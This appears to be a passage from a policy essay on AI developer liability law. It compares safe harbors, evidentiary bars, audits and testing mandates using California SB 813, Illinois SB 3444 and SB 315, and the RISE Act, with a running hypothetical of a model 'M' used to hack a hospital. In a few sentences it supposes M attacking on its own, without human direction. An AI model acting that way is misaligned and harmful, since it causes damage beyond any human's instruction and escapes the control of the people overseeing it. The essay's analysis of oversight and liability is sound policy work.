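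The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill for rewarding cooperation and early action instead of relying on lawsuits. This approach would have encouraged some candor, because the bill required certifiers to have a way to make developers disclose the risks they detected, and a company with a safe harbor has less to fear from disclosing them.

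The Senate committee thought the bill would instead give companies that used a certified model a reason not to examine its dangers, since nobody could then show that they had caused harm intentionally. Certifiers competing for customers might also lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed the shield, while industry groups objected to the bill's unclear standards and to being excluded from the certifying bodies.

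Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to amend it in April 2025. Under the amendment, certification would have created only a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with contrary evidence. The hospital's copy of the memo would probably have been enough to do so. Later versions dropped the presumption too, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

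Governor Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organizations by 1 January 2028, and no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met the state's standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". M's company could tell the jury that it passed an audit, and the hospital could answer that the auditor never tried the filter. The rule is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California argued for in 2025, when they told the Senate committee that courts could already consider good standards without granting immunity.

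Illinois's SB 3444 would have kept much more of the liability shield. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. It would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model's tests. Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

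The hospital's $20 million claim would survive, because its loss is too small and a criminal directed M. But if M had attacked on its own, a careless developer could owe nearly $1 billion for damage just below the line and nothing for damage just above it, so M's company would have reason to argue that its model did more harm than the victims claimed.

SB 3444 would also have made a candid record a greater legal risk for developers in the largest cases. Because the bill excused ordinary carelessness, victims could have won only by proving recklessness or intent, and a signed finding of danger would often have been their best proof. A developer without such a finding would have faced less legal risk than one that made the finding and released the model anyway. The bill limited this problem by requiring developers to describe how they test for thresholds. However, it waived the protocol and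 the report for a new model if the developer did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated. A company that wanted to keep its protection would therefore have had a reason not to look hard for differences.

The protocol condition was narrow too. It required only that the company had followed its protocol before release, so if M's company promised to monitor customers after release and then stopped, it would keep its protection.

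*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Weil told Munis that the bill offered near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said it would be very hard to prove that a company had intentionally done something involving AI. The advocacy group Secure AI Project told Wired that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability (quoted in Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). The group opposed the bill, and its poll question was broader than the bill.

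OpenAI changed its position in May. It told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" and that it had backed the bill for its contribution to common standards (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). SB 3444 is not known to have passed.

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a federal safe harbor for developers of AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use to serve clients. A developer would be immune from suits over a tool's errors if it published design and test information and told professionals about the model's known limitations. It would lose that immunity if it acted recklessly or engaged in misconduct, or if it failed to update the documents within about a month of discovering a new kind of failure.

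The RISE Act would not affect the hospital's claim, because the criminal was not a professional serving a client. If a doctor at the hospital had relied on M for a drug dose and M got it wrong, the patient could sue the doctor but probably not M's company. The bill links protection to disclosing known failures, so a company that hid one would be worse off than a company that published it. Its weakness is that a company that never tests M on drug doses has no known failure to disclose.

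| Proposal | Protection for the developer | Status | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Complete defense for a certified model, except for intentional misconduct | Amended in April 2025 | Fathom, 21 individuals, Reason Foundation | Consumer Attorneys of California, consumer and child-advocacy groups, California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet |
| SB 813 as signed | None; an audit counts as evidence | Law | Fathom, Alliance for Secure AI and others, for the July 2026 version | TechNet; the Chamber of Commerce unless amended |
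| SB 3444 | Immunity for the largest harms, unless intentional or reckless | Not known to have passed | OpenAI, which later disavowed the safe harbor | Anthropic, Secure AI Project |
| RISE Act | Immunity for errors in tools that professionals use | Not known to have passed | Lummis; Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, tentatively | Critics who say it moves too much risk to professionals |

### Penalties for not looking

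The fourth design leaves plaintiffs' rights unchanged and penalizes companies that fail to test. As the economic model showed, such a penalty can outweigh a company's reasons for avoiding bad news.

Product-safety law already combines this with the first design. Under 16 CFR 1115.11, the Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a company as knowing what it would have learned by investigating complaints carefully. A toy maker may deny that its report is an admission, but it cannot avoid the duty to report by ignoring complaints.

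Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual outside audits. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Auditors will have access to all the material they reasonably need. They must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe and explain any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls. State officials can see the full report, and the developer must publish a summary.

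If M's company had skipped a test in its framework, an auditor should find out. The hospital could then ask for a signed, independent account of the gap, and an audit that described the unfinished filter before the attack would be strong evidence that the company had been warned. But the audit checks whether the company kept its promises and followed the law, so an auditor could approve a developer whose framework was too weak to detect M's hacking ability. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that only the state's attorney general can enforce the statute, so the hospital can't sue under it.

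Mandatory tests would address the weak-framework problem. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes, Amodei called for a qualified third party to test the largest models for danger in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block models that failed. Under the policy proposal Anthropic published with the essay, evaluators would also read the developer's unredacted risk report and publicly state whether they disagreed with its main claims. M's company could then not prevent a finding from being made, and softening its own wording would achieve little if an outsider's conclusion appeared beside it.

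Finding enough good evaluators will be difficult. Business groups told California legislators that the supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent". The groups were opposing an auditing bill, but the Assembly committee thought their criticism might explain why none of the state's proposed audit mandates had passed. Keeping evaluators independent will also be difficult. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes an investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. SB 813 lets a company pay its auditor market rates but forbids payment that depends on the result.

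No new law is needed to hold a developer liable for what it should have known, because negligence already covers this where a court asks whether the company should have tested. The hospital would have to show which test a reasonable developer would have run and what it would have revealed. A fresh test of M, or a competitor's published results for a similar model, could provide this evidence. After an attack, however, any missing test looks obvious in hindsight, which can be unfair to developers. A list of required tests, settled in advance, would reduce some of that unfairness, provided that completing the list counted only as evidence of care and did not guarantee protection from liability.

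### What each design costs the hospital

| Design | What the hospital loses | What it can still prove | Effect on the developer's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report is not an admission | The argument that publishing conceded fault | Everything else, including what the company knew | Small encouragement to report early |
| Bar on use in lawsuits | The determination and perhaps the test data | M's ability, the criminal's requests, and what the company should have known | Strongest protection for frank writing |
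| Safe harbor | Possibly the whole claim, depending on the bill | Whatever defeats the immunity, usually recklessness or intent | Encourages whatever earns protection, and may discourage evidence of knowledge |
| Penalty for not looking | Nothing | What the company knew, and what a proper test would have shown | More tests, but no extra comfort for those who write frankly |

Victims' lawyers object to protecting these determinations because a company controls most of the evidence about its own model. If a bar on use covered the memo about M, the company could tell the jury how carefully it had tested M, but the hospital could not show that a member of the safety group had objected. A fair bar would have to end once the company relied on the assessment in its own defense, as attorney-client privilege does. Even then, the hospital could not use the memo if the company chose not to rely on the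 assessment.

Paper compliance is a bigger problem for safe harbors. Publishing a protocol takes little effort, and if publication is enough to earn immunity, a developer has little reason to write a demanding one. Supporters can reply that the conditions can be stricter, as in the first version of SB 813, which required a certifier to find that the developer exercised "heightened care". But certification would still have been based on the model at one moment, and the Senate committee doubted that any such process could anticipate all the risks of systems that keep changing.

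Defenders of protection have a serious argument that, without it, companies may avoid writing candid reports, and a victim gains nothing from the right to demand a memo that employees were afraid to write. General Motors' list of forbidden words shows how a company may write when it expects every report to reach a jury. The argument is stronger for informal messages and voluntary tests than for the main determinations, which the largest AI developers have kept publishing despite the legal exposure.

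A narrower rule could address developers' fear of being punished for what they knew. A legislature could let the hospital use the determination in full to win compensation, but bar the jury from relying on it for punitive damages if the developer had put the promised safeguards in place before releasing the model. M's company released M with an unfinished filter, so the rule would not protect it. A developer that found the danger and finished the filter would know in advance that its determination could not be used to justify punitive damages. Current law should usually produce the same result, but the developer has to trust a jury to reach it. The parties would still argue about whether the filter was finished, so the developer would need an honest record of that as well.
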